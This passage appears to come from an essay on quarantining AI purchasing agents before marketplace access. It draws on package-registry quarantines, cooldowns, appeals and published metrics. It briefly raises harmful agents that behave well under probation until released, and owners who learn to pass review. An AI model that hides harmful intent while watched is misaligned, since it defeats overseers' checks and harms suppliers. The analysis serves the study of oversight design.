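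Both remedies depend on knowing roughly how much harm an unchecked agent does. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of complex tasks in advance. If the marketplace guessed a loss of $0.50 per order and charged that amount, the unchecked agent would still be $0.50 cheaper. Certificates also favour large owners, who can spread the cost over more orders. A marketplace that relies on them should offer a cheaper certificate for a smaller set of permissions, or let a probation record replace part of the test.

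A slow quarantine can by itself cause adverse selection. Suppose 1,000 agents apply, 20 of them harmful, and a rival marketplace admits agents without a quarantine. If half of the harmless agents leave for the rival and the harmful ones stay, the harmful share rises from 2% to 3.9%. If three-quarters leave, it rises to 7.5%. Reviewers might respond to the higher share with longer holds, which would drive away more harmless agents. The harmful share would fall instead if harmful agents were less patient than harmless ones, since a thief may prefer a marketplace without checks. Tomašev and colleagues present no data on which agents would leave, so a platform should ask owners who withdraw their agents why they did so.

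### Evidence from software quarantines

PyPI runs one of the few quarantines with published results. An administrator can hide a reported project so that people can't install it, and can later restore or remove it. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024. They released one and removed the others. The released project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed this after hearing from the administrators.

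False holds may be more common than one release in 140 suggests. Any harmless project that administrators removed by mistake is counted as a removal, just like malware. An owner who gave up without replying left no evidence of a mistake. Removal is also nearly irreversible, which makes it harder to check old decisions. And people whose email provider PyPI had blocked may never have created a project.

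The figure describes projects that PyPI quarantined because someone had reported them as malware, whereas the purchasing agent only lacks a certificate. The share of harmless applicants should therefore be much higher in the marketplace's quarantine, and so should the share it releases.

PyPI worried about harming legitimate projects when it planned to automate quarantine. One idea was to act only on reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one other user. An automatic version has since quarantined telnyx, a legitimate package, 3 hours and 42 minutes after an attacker uploaded a malicious release. Another package, litellm, which is normally installed 15–20 million times a week, entered quarantine after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then, people had downloaded its malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Both holds were justified, but PyPI had designed quarantine to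 hide a whole project, so a hold can also cut off people who want an older, safe version.

In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. These are good response times, but PyPI's review of the year doesn't include the number of mistaken quarantines or successful appeals. *CHASE* (2026) cites a survey in which people who run registries named high false-positive rates as a major barrier to automatic scanning.

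The pnpm rule is a closer comparison for the purchasing agent, because it blocks releases for missing evidence. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others, 92 in total. More than half of these failures came from fixes or other updates that maintainers had published for older versions.

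The same rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks. Attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding their own evidence. A looser rule, which compared each release only with others in the same version line, would have prevented up to 59 of the 92 failures but missed three of the 17 attacks. Neither rule could distinguish a recent harmless update from an attack using publication records alone.

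### What waiting periods achieve

Many developers now hold every new package release for a fixed time, so that others can find malware first, and the hold then ends automatically. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. A seven-day wait would have kept out four more, but delayed every harmless release by another six days. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

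These figures probably make short waits look more effective than they are, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024. A seven-day wait would have released it more than three years before its discovery.

There is no agreed length for the wait. The editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before it proposes an upgrade. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined early users of a waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, and found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. The developers may simply have followed a tool. Warnings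 from security-checking software had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and the default in one such checker is seven days.

Another objection to waiting, made in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that cautious developers rely on others to install a release first and discover its problems. The objection is weaker for packages whose code can be inspected on the first day, because automatic scanners can find some malware without installing it in a real project. But it applies strongly to agents, because their conduct can't be inspected until they act. If the purchasing agent spent seven days in quarantine without placing an order, the marketplace would learn almost nothing about its conduct.

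Most waiting periods have an exception for urgent repairs. Dependabot lets security updates through at once, and Hex, which installs packages for the Elixir language, ends the wait if the version in use has a known fault. The marketplace should exempt an urgent fix to an agent only if there is a published warning about the flaw, since any owner can call an update urgent.

### Safeguards and their weak points

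The first safeguard is a written reason for the hold, with the rule and the evidence behind it. The reason helps only if the owner can check it. In the Outlook case, senders got error messages saying that their network was blocked, but one company found that it wasn't on Microsoft's block list. A reason such as "security concerns" would be just as useless to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would know what to do if the reason were "No clean orders from new suppliers; 40 needed", which wouldn't reveal any secret detector.

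The marketplace should also list everything the agent must do to end the hold, and check that the agent can do each item within its current limits. Owners will then work towards the list and perhaps nothing else, so the final tests need to include listings the agent hasn't seen. The marketplace should add items only if it has new, dated evidence about the agent, not just because the agent has completed the old ones.

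A deadline forces a decision, but it can also lead reviewers to rush the last cases or extend them all. The marketplace should allow one extension and require a reason for it. It also needs to make clear when probation starts. Dependabot's waiting period for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds, runs from the date of the code rather than its release, so code finished 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately. If the marketplace counted from the date of application, an agent that waited three weeks for its access keys would lose half of a six-week probation before its first order.

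An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. That person may still rely on the same faulty log, so the agent's owner should be able to submit its own records. Appeals also take time from other cases. If reviewers can close 44 cases a week but receive 40 new agents and eight appeals, the backlog grows by four cases a week. A separate appeals reviewer avoids this but costs more. Small developers are the least likely to appeal, because preparing a case may cost more than the agent earns.

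If an agent has a real but minor fault, helping its owner fix it can shorten the hold more than an appeal would. PyPI sent more than 20 owners guidance on correcting violations, although it had released only one project by the end of 2024. Owners can't modify a quarantined project, so they presumably need an administrator's help to fix it. The marketplace could give the manufacturer a test copy of the quarantine to try corrections in. But detailed help may teach a dishonest owner how to pass review. A reviewer who suggested a repair may also be too ready to approve it, so someone else should judge the result.

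### Release or expulsion at the deadline

A deadline needs a default outcome for cases still undecided when it passes. The main argument for release is that the platform then bears the consequences of its own delay, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. Release also prevents a harmless agent from being held indefinitely in a backlog. The danger is that a harmful agent is released too if reviewers don't decide its case in time. Dishonest owners could submit extra applications to keep reviewers busy, although limits per owner would make this harder.

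Expulsion protects suppliers when the evidence is incomplete, and it gives owners a definite answer they can appeal. But it punishes owners for the platform's lack of staff. With 40 arrivals and 30 decisions a week, the marketplace would expel ten agents a week without a review, nearly all of them harmless. If they all applied again, arrivals would rise to 50 a week and the reviewers would fall further behind.

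Whether full access or expulsion is the better default depends on the evidence already collected. In the earlier example, an agent with 300 clean tasks had about a 1.1% chance of being harmful. Using the illustrative figures, giving that agent full access is worth about 4,400 on average, compared with zero for expelling it. If the agent has an unresolved alarm and one alarm in seven is real, full access is worth about −63,000.

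Release at the deadline also doesn't have to mean full access. On Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, a new package version first enters a branch called unstable. It moves automatically to the testing branch after two to ten days, depending partly on its urgency. It reaches the stable branch only through a separate release process. The marketplace could similarly use different defaults for different cases:

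| Why the case is still open | Default at the deadline |
|---|---|
| The record is clean and the tests are complete, but nobody has decided | Move the agent to the first release step, with a cap of $8,000 a day |
| The owner hasn't supplied a missing item | Close the application without a mark on the owner's record |
| A serious alarm is unresolved | Extend the hold once by a week, then expel the agent with a right to appeal |

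The last default will sometimes expel a harmless agent. The marketplace should record that it never confirmed a breach, so that the owner's next agent doesn't start with a bad record.

### Figures a platform should publish

Four figures would let owners and auditors judge whether a quarantine holds harmless agents too long. Each can mislead by itself.

| Figure | How it can mislead | What to publish with it |
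|---|---|---|
| Median stay | It may leave out agents that are still waiting | The number still in quarantine and how long they have been there |
| Release rate | Mistaken expulsions look like correct ones | The result of an outside review of some expulsions |
| Appeals won | Owners who gave up don't appeal | The number of appeals, and of owners who withdrew |
| Harm after release | A short follow-up misses later harm | The number of agents followed, for how long, and their losses |

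Suppose ten agents enter quarantine together. Four leave after three weeks, and six are still there after 20. The median stay of the four that left is three weeks, but the median for all ten will be at least 20 weeks. The marketplace should also publish separate figures for small developers, because an average dominated by large manufacturers could hide the fact that small owners can't afford the certificate.

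An outside reviewer can estimate the share of expulsions that were mistaken by reviewing a random sample of them from scratch. If 5 of 50 expelled agents were harmless, the estimated share is 10%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 21%. The reviewer would need the original logs and the listings the agents read, so the marketplace has to keep both after an expulsion.

The reviewer still can't see how an expelled agent would have behaved later. To learn more, the marketplace could randomly choose one in ten of the agents it would otherwise expel without a confirmed breach and let them continue for another month under the quarantine limits. If most of them work without a fault, the expulsion rule is probably too strict. The trial would expose suppliers to some harmful agents, and the marketplace should cover any losses. The trial would also miss any harmful agent that behaves well until its release.
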